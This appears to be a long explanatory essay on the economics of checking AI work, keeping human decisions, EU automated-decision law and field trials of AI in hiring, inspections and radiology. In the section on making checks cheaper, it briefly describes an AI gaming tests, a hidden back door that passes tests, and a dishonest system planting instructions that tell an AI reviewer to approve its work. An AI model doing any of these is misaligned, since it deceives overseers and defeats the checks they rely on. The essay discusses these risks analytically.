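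The paper also shows how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time per case. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught only 9 per cent of the AI's errors. These results are consistent with a worker who saves time and checks badly, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

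### Cheap work and scarce checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same problem to a whole economy. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known ÷ expert's experience

Computing power can grow for as long as companies keep building data centres. Checking depends on people, who gain experience slowly. The time until the truth is known ranges from milliseconds for code that won't compile to years for an investment in a start-up, and somebody has to answer for the result throughout. A firm automates a task if that costs less than a person's wage, and can afford to verify it if the cost is within its budget for checking. This gives four combinations:

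| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial Zone" | "Runaway Risk Zone" |
| **Expensive to automate** | "Human Artisan Zone" | "Pure Tacit Zone" |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Catalini and colleagues expect some of them to move to the right as well, where checking costs more, because people learn to check work by doing it and automation leaves them less practice. In the simple version of their model, halving the hours of practice eventually halves experts' experience, which doubles the cost of every check if wages stay the same. An insurer that gives all its simple claims to software may have nobody on its staff in ten years who can recognise a bad decision. Simulated practice could replace some of this experience. Experts who correct the AI also produce data for training it, so checking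 helps automate more of the work that needs checking.

If AI agents do more work while the number of checkers stays constant, unchecked work can grow faster than total work. Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks a day, people can check 600 of them, and one in ten of the unchecked tasks goes against what the users wanted. That makes 40 bad results a day. If the agents do 10,000 tasks and people can still check only 600, there are 940 bad results, so ten times as much work produces more than twenty times as many bad results.

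Firms may not stop before that point, because they don't always pay for their mistakes. In the insurance example, a $4 check is justified when a mistake costs $2,000. If the insurer bears only $100 of that and its customers bear the rest, unreviewed AI costs the insurer $4.50 per claim, checked AI $5.62 and the handler $12. The insurer will choose unreviewed AI, even though it costs $80.50 per claim when customers' losses are included. It will pay for checks only if it bears at least $135 of each mistake, or just under 7 per cent of the $2,000.

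Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why unverified use can be rational for each firm but harmful overall. They add that checking produces tools and knowledge that benefit other firms, which gives each firm another reason to do too little of it. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, the cheaper product may also drive out the better one. Their remedies include strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make the firm pay for more of the harm.

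The argument about incentives is convincing, but the predictions for the whole economy are less well supported. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate either cost from data, and their result depends on which changes faster. They also assume unverified work has no productive value, which is too harsh. Unreviewed AI was the right choice for claims where a mistake cost only $50, because it was correct 96 per cent of the time. The danger lies in work where both checking and mistakes are expensive.

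### Paying for accuracy instead

An organisation that can't afford to check an AI's work could buy a more accurate system instead. If each mistake costs the insurer $2,000, cutting the AI's error rate from 4 to 2 per cent saves $40 per claim when claims go unchecked, but only about $8 when each claim gets the $4 check. Accuracy is therefore worth most where checking is difficult, but it becomes increasingly expensive to improve.

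Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat an AI system's accuracy as something a firm can choose on a continuous scale. The firm pays a fixed cost for engineers, plus the costs of training data, training computation and running the system. A more accurate system saves more labour, which Li and colleagues measure by how much uncertainty the AI removes. For example, if workers normally have to narrow down 500 possible animal species to one, and the AI narrows them down to five, the workers only have to choose among those five. The firm keeps paying for accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. It may stop before the AI can do the whole task, which Li and colleagues call partial automation.

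To estimate the cost curve, the MIT-led team trained an image-recognition model in 80 settings, varying the number of categories, the amount of data and the size of the model. For a task with two categories, a small system saved 80 per cent of the labour, and one trained with four times the data and a hundred times the computation saved 91 per cent. For a task with 500 categories, the same increase raised the saving from 35 to 75 per cent. The last few percentage points, which a firm would need before it could do without the worker, are expensive.

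The team then applied the curve to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as inspecting baggage. They took the error rates that employers normally accept from a survey of 3,778 people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated how complex each task was, and researchers checked its answers. The table shows how much of the pay for the visual part of these tasks goes to work that would be worth automating.

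| Who shares the AI system | Partial automation | Full automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own | 8.4% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| The whole economy shares one system per task | 3.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only when each firm builds its own system. When firms share a system, almost everything is fully automated, because thousands of users split the cost of the last few points of accuracy. One system for the whole economy is the upper limit of sharing, but sharing within narrow industries already brings full automation to 96.7 per cent. Companies now commonly rent general-purpose models from a few suppliers, which is closer to sharing than to building their own.

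These are also shares of a small total, since even with full sharing the automated work accounts for less than 4 per cent of all US pay. Airport security screeners, the most affected occupation when narrow industries share systems, would have about 24 per cent of their working time automated. The effect on their job depends on how the remaining tasks fit together.

The estimates make automation look more attractive than it is, partly because they leave out the work of checking. Workers in the model spend time in proportion to the uncertainty that the AI leaves, but they spend none finding out which of its answers to doubt. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time doesn't save 95 per cent of the labour if someone has to check every answer to find the wrong 5 per cent. The estimates also leave out cases where an organisation would accept a mistake from an employee but not from a machine,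 because full automation in the model only means matching the usual human error rate.

### What could make checking cheaper

A formal proof is the strongest kind of check. The AI writes its argument in a language that a simple program can verify step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI or follow its reasoning. Catalini and colleagues point out that people can safely use a system they don't understand if they can verify what it produces. But a proof only establishes the statement that somebody wrote down. An insurer could prove that its software never pays more than the policy limit, but not that a customer's floor was flooded. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related method, a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly on particular data, though the program could still be the wrong one or the data false.

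Tests are easier to write, and they suit software because a computer can run thousands of them in minutes. They cover only the situations someone thought of, so a claims system could pass every test based on last year's files and still mishandle a new kind of claim, such as one for a burst aquarium. An AI that aims to pass the tests may also find ways to pass without doing the job. Deliberate sabotage is even harder to catch. Tomašev and colleagues describe a hidden back door that allows a later attack but leaves the program working normally, so it passes the tests.

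A second AI can review work that can't be checked by a proof or a test, such as a letter to a customer. Suppose an AI reviewer costs $0.50 per claim and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, the same share as a human reviewer who costs $4. If each missed mistake costs $2,000, switching to the AI reviewer lowers the total cost per claim from $20.82 to $17.32. But if the AI reviewer tends to miss the same mistakes as the first system, it may catch only 20 per cent. The true cost per claim is then $65.08, and the insurer should have kept the claims handler. Its records would still show that a reviewer had approved every claim.

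Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence, because the amount of apparently verified work rises while its real quality falls. Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80 per cent of errors would together miss 4 per cent, whereas two copies of the same model could both miss the same 20 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest paying several agents according to whether they agree with the majority, but agents with the same blind spot will agree on the wrong answer. A dishonest system could also hide instructions in its work that tell the reviewer to approve it. These problems matter especially in AI research, where the work under review may become part of the next reviewer.

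Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed cases to test human approvers. This would also expose an AI reviewer that approves everything, but the insurer can plant only the kinds of mistake it already knows about.

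## Which jobs can AI perform when people keep some decisions?

An AI system can take over most of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the whole job. The decisions that stay with people limit how much the job can speed up, even if they take only a small part of the day. People keep some decisions because AI makes them badly or because checking its work takes too much effort, but they also keep some that AI would make better than they would.

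### From tasks to jobs

Economists usually study automation task by task. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down, but make people more productive in non-routine tasks, such as solving an unfamiliar problem or persuading a customer. Language models have made this distinction less clear, because they handle many tasks for which nobody has written rules. Catalini and colleagues think the important distinction now is whether anyone can measure the work.

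Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the task model that most economists now use. In this model, production consists of many tasks, and firms give each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. Innovation has a reinstatement effect, because it creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as auditing claims software. Higher productivity may also increase demand for the product.

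The model led researchers to score occupations by their exposure to AI. In one widely used scheme, a task is exposed if using a language model would at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. Gans considers this approach a good place to start, but objects to crossing exposed tasks off a job's list one by one, because the remaining tasks may grow or change.

### When a fifth of the work stays with people

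For example, a claims handler spends 20 per cent of her time on decisions that the insurer won't delegate, and AI makes everything else ten times faster (the figures are invented). Work that used to take her 100 hours now takes 20 + 80/10 = 28 hours, so her output rises about 3.6 times. If the AI did its part instantly, the work would still take 20 hours, so her output can never rise more than five times. In general, if people keep a share r of the work and the rest becomes s times faster:

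output multiple = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r)/s)

| Share of working time that people keep | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | None |

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Making the AI ten times better raises output more than fivefold when people keep 1 per cent of the work, but hardly at all when they keep half.

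The formula assumes that each claim needs as much of the handler's time as before. If the AI's summaries let her decide twice as fast, the work takes 18 hours and her output rises 5.6-fold. But her decisions may become harder if she no longer does the tasks that prepared her for them. Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, studies tasks that teach people something useful for other tasks. Automating the first few of them may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some automatable tasks to stay good at the rest. A handler might keep reading damage reports that software could read, because reading them helps her decide. Automating the remaining tasks of this kind adds more than automating the first few did.

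### More valuable work or fewer jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. Gans points out that the firm might instead need fewer people. The outcome depends largely on demand.

If an office of 100 claims handlers becomes 3.6 times as productive and the number of claims stays the same, it needs only 28 handlers. In other lines of work, lower prices bring in more customers. The table assumes that the AI is free and that prices, like labour costs, fall to 28 per cent of their old level.

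| Extra demand from a 1% price cut | Total demand afterwards | Workers needed, from 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 28 |
| 0.5% | 1.9 times | 53 |
| 1% | 3.6 times | 100 |
| 1.5% | 6.7 times | 189 |

Claims handling belongs near the top of the table, because the number of claims doesn't rise when they become cheaper to process. Legal advice may belong further down, because many people who could use a lawyer don't hire one at today's prices. An industry can also move up the table over time. Bessen (2018) uses a simple model of demand to explain why employment in the American textile, steel and car industries first rose and then fell as they automated. Demand responded strongly to lower prices at first but weakly later.

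Workers who stay may earn more or less than before, depending on which tasks they lose. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes a comparison by David Autor and Neil Thompson of two kinds of clerk who both spent much of their time on arithmetic and spotting discrepancies. Computers took over these tasks in both jobs, but wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson argue that removing the simple tasks makes a job more expert, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise even as employment falls. Removing the expert tasks opens the job to more people, so pay can fall even as employment rises.

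A claims handler who keeps only the difficult decisions is in the accounting clerk's position. If the AI makes those decisions and she keeps the phone calls, she is closer to the inventory clerk. Her abilities matter too. Freund and Mann point out in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that the remaining tasks become more important, and not everyone who was good at the old mix of tasks is good at the ones that remain.

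### When a weak task spoils the rest

The 20 per cent example treats tasks as separate and counts only the time they take. In many jobs, doing one task badly reduces the value of the others. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between several tasks. The quality of the result is the quality of each task multiplied together.

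A simple version with invented figures shows how this works. A handler has to investigate, decide and explain her decision, and the quality of each task equals the share of the day she spends on it. The day's work is worth $1,000 multiplied by the quality of each of the three tasks. If she divides her time equally, the value is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × $1,000 = $37. A tool that investigates at 80 per cent quality lets her spend half the day on each of the other tasks, which raises the value to 0.8 × 1/2 × 1/2 × $1,000 = $200. With a second tool that explains decisions equally well, she can spend the whole day deciding, and the value is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 × $1,000 = $640.

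Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It can justify using a machine that is worse than the person it replaces. In the example, the tool investigates at 30 per cent quality and the handler at 33 per cent, but using the tool still doubles the value of the day to $75 because she does the other two tasks better.

It can also lead a firm to buy several tools at once or none. If each 80 per cent tool costs $250 a day, the insurer loses $50 with one tool but makes $140 with two. An insurer that tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was worth having. A third tool that made the decisions at 80 per cent quality would reduce the value of the day from $640 to $512, although it would save the handler's wages.

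Her decision is now the bottleneck, and much more depends on it than before. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation for this reason. They conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace. Gans adds that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative, because the employer can threaten to do without the worker.

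The focus mechanism works only for tasks that people do better when they give them more attention. Negotiations and difficult diagnoses may well be such tasks, but someone who can decide a small claim in five minutes is unlikely to decide it any better in an hour. The 20 per cent example is the better guide for work like small claims.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how much is lost when their tasks are separated. In a weak bundle, a firm can give some tasks to AI and leave a person with a narrower job. It then needs fewer people unless demand grows enough. In a strong bundle, removing tasks damages the rest of the job, so AI improves the work without replacing the worker. A talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle. As well as reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult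 surgeons and decide hard cases. The profession is hiring at record levels, although Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace it.

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans shows that a strong bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a senior handler could keep her job because her decisions depend on knowing the file, while the assistant who prepared the file loses his.

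### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the growth of whole economies. Total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume it is below one, which makes every task a weak link. If σ is 0.5 and two tasks each have an output of 10, total output is 5. Increasing one task's output tenfold raises the total to 9.1, and making it infinite raises the total only to 10.

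Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but people and machines had improved at their actual rates, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving machines new tasks rather than from improving them at tasks they already did. The exact figure is uncertain, partly because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they call "heroic".

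Their forecasts depend heavily on how quickly the last tasks are automated. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, the model produces infinite income around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to this question of timing. The two groups disagree more about how long people will keep doing some tasks than about how well AI will do the others.

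### How one decision blocks its neighbours

Keeping a decision takes up a person's time and can also stop AI from doing the work on either side of it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step, or an AI can do it and a person can check the result. The AI can also run several neighbouring steps as a chain, with a person checking only the final result.

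If the AI fails, it tries again, and a person checks each attempt. The expected time for a chain is therefore the time for one check, including writing the instructions, divided by the chance that every step succeeds:

expected time = time to check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The next table uses numbers from one of the paper's examples, treated as minutes and applied to an insurance claim.

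| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | Chance that the AI succeeds | Expected time using AI for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Decide which damage the policy covers | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the settlement | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the handler should do the first two and the AI only the third, and the claim takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If the AI runs all three steps and the handler checks only the draft, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The AI then makes the coverage decision, even though the handler is better at it, because stopping for her would break the chain of AI steps.

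Requiring her to make this six-minute decision herself therefore adds almost 20 minutes per claim. If the rule only required her to check the decision, the AI could read the file and propose a decision for her to check, then draft the settlement for a second check. This would take 12.3 + 4.4 = 16.7 minutes, about one minute more than the full chain. The exact form of a rule about human decisions can thus affect the time taken more than whether there is a rule at all.

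The order of a job's steps can also affect how easy they are to automate. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If the two kinds of steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI can run both with a single check, and the job takes about 24 minutes. Two jobs with the same exposure score can therefore have different amounts of automation.

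Chains also make progress uneven. In one example, a job has a hard step followed by an easy one. Raising the AI's success rate on the easy step from 60 to 90 per cent shortens the job by only about two minutes, because a person still does the hard step. Above about 92 per cent, chaining the two steps becomes worthwhile, and a rise from 93 to 99 per cent saves five minutes. A firm that saw little benefit from several generations of AI could suddenly have reason to reorganise.

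That reorganisation may change who does what. When work passes from one person's job to another's, the first person has to explain the work so far. An AI chain that covers steps from both jobs removes this handover as well as the reviews in between. But Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because AI can also make handovers easier, which favours specialists.

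The large saving in the example depends on the generous assumption that the handler notices every failure by looking only at the draft. The three-step chain fails about three times in four. If she catches only 80 per cent of the failures and the AI tries again after each one she catches, about 37 per cent of the settlements she eventually accepts will be wrong, compared with about 2 per cent when the AI only drafts. If the AI succeeds 95 per cent of the time at each step, the chain's error rate among accepted settlements falls to about 3 per cent. Long chains are therefore much safer for reliable systems, or for work such as code where a test can catch most failures.

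There is some evidence that people already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined exposure scores with records of how people used Claude, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. AI's runs of consecutive tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. In a second dataset, where practitioners had recorded the order of the steps, processes used less AI when their exposed steps were more scattered, but the occupational data showed no clear effect of this kind.

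These results are associations, and neighboring tasks may resemble a step in ways the comparison doesn't account for. The usage records come from chatbot conversations, so they probably understate the chains of tasks that agents can now run.

### Why people keep decisions that AI makes better

Accuracy is only one consideration in choosing whether a person or an AI should decide. Suppose an AI gets 1 per cent of insurance claims wrong and costs $0.50 per claim, while a human handler gets 2 per cent wrong and costs $10 per claim. If each mistake costs $2,000, keeping the handler costs an average of $29.50 more per claim, including the cost of mistakes. An insurer might still keep the handler if customers, courts or regulators value a human decision at more than that.

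Liability is one source of such value. An insurer can't shift the blame for a wrongful refusal to its software, so it may want an employee who can explain the decision and whom it can discipline for carelessness. Albrecht's *You are not a horse* lists surgery, aviation, structural engineering and financial advice given under a legal duty to the client as higher-stakes fields, where the damage from an error far exceeds the savings from cheaper work. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to insure AI's results to become scarce and valuable. They also expect firms to adopt a "sandwich", in which people set the goal, machines do the work, and people check it and accept responsibility.

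Irreversible harm is another reason for people to keep a decision. The calculation for chains of steps allows the AI to retry after a failure, but a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg can't undo the mistake. Somebody has to check such a step beforehand, so the AI can't complete the chain on its own. An AI that makes fewer errors than a person might also repeat the same error across thousands of cases before anyone notices.

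Some people want a person to be responsible for decisions that affect them. A family whose claim fails may want to question whoever made the decision, and may accept the result more readily if that person has listened. Customers may also pay more for human work. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes an argument by the economist Alex Imas that, as AI makes cognitive work cheap, spending will move towards goods and services that people buy partly because humans produce them. This could protect jobs without any law, but only where the customers who want a person can afford one.

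### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives legal force to part of this preference. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

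Because of the word "solely", a firm might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency that had largely determined it. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority as well as formal authority.

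Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not processing ordinary insurance claims for flooded floors.

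Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards explaining how to comply.

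Neither article requires a person to make every decision. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and override a system, which usually allows the AI to propose a decision first. Article 22 often lets a firm automate the decision and involve a person only when a customer asks. If one customer in fifty asks, and a review takes as long as the original decision did, the time people spend on decisions falls from 20 per cent of the old working time to 0.4 per cent. This raises the upper limit on output from five times to 250 times. The insurer no longer needs handlers for ordinary claims, only a small appeals team. AI can therefore perform a whole job even though the law guarantees a human decision to anyone who wants one.

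### Will these limits last?

Many of the reasons for people to keep a decision weaken as AI improves. Better systems make fewer errors, insurers gain the records they need to price the remaining risk, and customers get used to dealing with software. Albrecht expects law and liability to protect surgeons and pilots for now, but accepts that this could change. Catalini and colleagues go further and call the present arrangement, with people in the loop, "dynamically unstable". They expect AI agents to acquire the judgment that economists reserve for people in their models, while competition rewards firms that stop checking the agents' work.

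Automating the rest of a job also makes the decisions people keep a bigger limit on output. Before AI, making half of the handler's decisions ten times faster would have raised her output by about 10 per cent. Once everything else is ten times faster, her decisions fill 71 per cent of her day, and the same change would raise her output by 47 per cent. A manager who had never thought the decisions worth delegating would now have a strong reason to try delegating them.

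This pressure has limits. A perfect, free AI would save the insurer at most $50 per claim, which is the handler's pay plus the cost of her mistakes. If a customer values a human decision at $60 and will pay for it, better AI alone won't lead the insurer to replace her. The argument for erosion is stronger where speed matters, because a competitor who delegates can then win the whole market rather than save a few dollars per claim.

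The law doesn't automatically follow costs either. The EU has postponed Article 14 without repealing it, and the SCHUFA ruling extended protections against automated decisions to a practice that lenders had long treated as ordinary. But courts can rule only on cases that reach them, and keeping a person's signature on a decision takes little effort. Human control is most likely to erode where a person still signs, the AI is nearly always right, and neither the customer nor the regulator can tell whether anybody reviewed the decision.

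## What happened when organisations handed decisions over?

Most of the field evidence concerns software that advises a person who makes the final decision. In a few trials, AI has made part of the decision itself. Companies that sell coding agents have recently begun to publish figures on how often users let the agents act without approval.

### When people could overrule the advice

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, managers learned whether an applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group but could still hire whomever they liked. The firms' 131 locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare those that already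 had it with those that didn't. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired without it.

Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. If they had overruled it because they noticed something it missed, their hires should have lasted longer. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes rather than superior knowledge.

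Nobody assigned managers at random to overrule the test, so other differences between them could explain part of this result. Managers also care about more than how long a new hire stays. Their main duty was to fill vacancies, and a manager who needs someone on Monday may sensibly take a weaker applicant who can start then.

*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways for Boston's inspections department to choose which restaurants to inspect for hygiene: the inspectors' own discretion, a simple ranking by average past violations, and a machine-learning model that used more data. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), reports that both algorithms predicted substantially better than the inspectors, but that the department's decisions didn't improve.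 Inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to pursue other goals, but did no better on those goals either.

The team also interviewed 55 inspections departments. Some had tried using data to decide where to send inspectors, but all of them left the inspectors considerable authority. A department like this can pay for a much better model and gain nothing from it. This is the opposite of rubber-stamping, because the inspectors had both formal and real authority and used it badly.

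### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

An experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) helps explain when overriding an AI is a mistake. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past chest X-ray cases. Each radiologist saw some cases with only the image, some with the image and an AI's estimated probability of each disease, some with the image and the patient's clinical history, and some with all three. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

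The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their average performance. They did do better on average when they saw the clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's, but they gave the AI too little weight and treated its estimate as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image.

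An invented example shows why the second error matters. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the radiologist's estimate to 50 per cent. The AI also reports 50 per cent, based on the same shadow. The right estimate is still 50 per cent, because the AI's report adds no new evidence. The shadow multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 9 by nine, which gives 1 to 1. A radiologist who counts the AI's report as a separate clue multiplies by nine again and gets 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. Even if she discounts the report and multiplies by only three, she gets 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

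Agarwal and colleagues prove that double counting can make the AI's help harmful, but that giving the AI too little weight can't do so on its own. They find that, given how radiologists actually behave, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. Many more would go to the assisted radiologist if radiologists combined the information correctly, so training might make the assistance more useful. The AI in the experiment was an image classifier from 2019, and a newer system that could also read the clinical history would leave the radiologist with less to add.

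Overriding the software therefore makes more sense for someone who has relevant information it lacks, such as the clinical history, than for someone who has looked at the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. The managers and inspectors probably had some information their algorithms lacked, but it was not enough to make up for their own errors.

The radiologists' results fit an older pattern. In a meta-analysis cited by *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This was especially true in decision-making tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few tested anything like a current model.

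Newer work has not clearly overturned this finding. *Collaborating with AI Agents* reports an experiment, led by Sinan Aral and Harang Ju at MIT, in which people with AI were 60 per cent more productive, partly because they sent 23 per cent fewer social messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say* (2025). The experiment compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether the AI would have done better alone. Trials that divided the work between people and AI have had better results than trials in which both made the same judgment.

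### AI interviews the applicant and a person decides

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that fills customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or choose between the two. The company received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, 67,056 were eligible for random assignment, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 assigned directly to a human or an AI.

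The company delegated only the gathering of information to the AI. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and decided how to follow up on answers. Human recruiters reviewed every interview, looked at a separate test of language and analytical skills, and decided whom to hire.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73 per cent of applicants in the AI group and 8.70 per cent in the human group, or about one more offer per hundred applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 per cent more likely to get a job and stay for at least a month, mostly because of the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6 per cent more likely to still be in the job after a month. This suggests that recruiters had not just become less strict, because the additional hires should then have left sooner. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) find no fall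 in the productivity of the people hired.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to consistency. When many recruiters conduct interviews, the differences between them add noise to the information about applicants. Using a single AI system reduces that noise. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

Part of the result may have another explanation. In the human group, recruiters judged only applicants they had interviewed themselves, while in the AI group they judged applicants they had never spoken to. So the experiment changed both who asked the questions and whether the recruiter making the judgement had taken part in the interview. Recruiters gave AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Having a second recruiter judge the human interviews would separate the two effects.

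The AI interviews also had drawbacks. Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7 per cent. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes from an AI interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so the extra checking offset some of the work saved. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

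### AI decides how many doctors look

Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read the scan. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, and only scans with a score of 10 got a second reader. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

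The AI had no power to clear a woman or call her back for further tests. At worst, its sorting could leave a scan with one reader instead of two. The table shows the results, with detection rates from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
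| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The screening workload fell by 44 per cent. If workload means the number of readings, about one scan in nine must have had a second reader.

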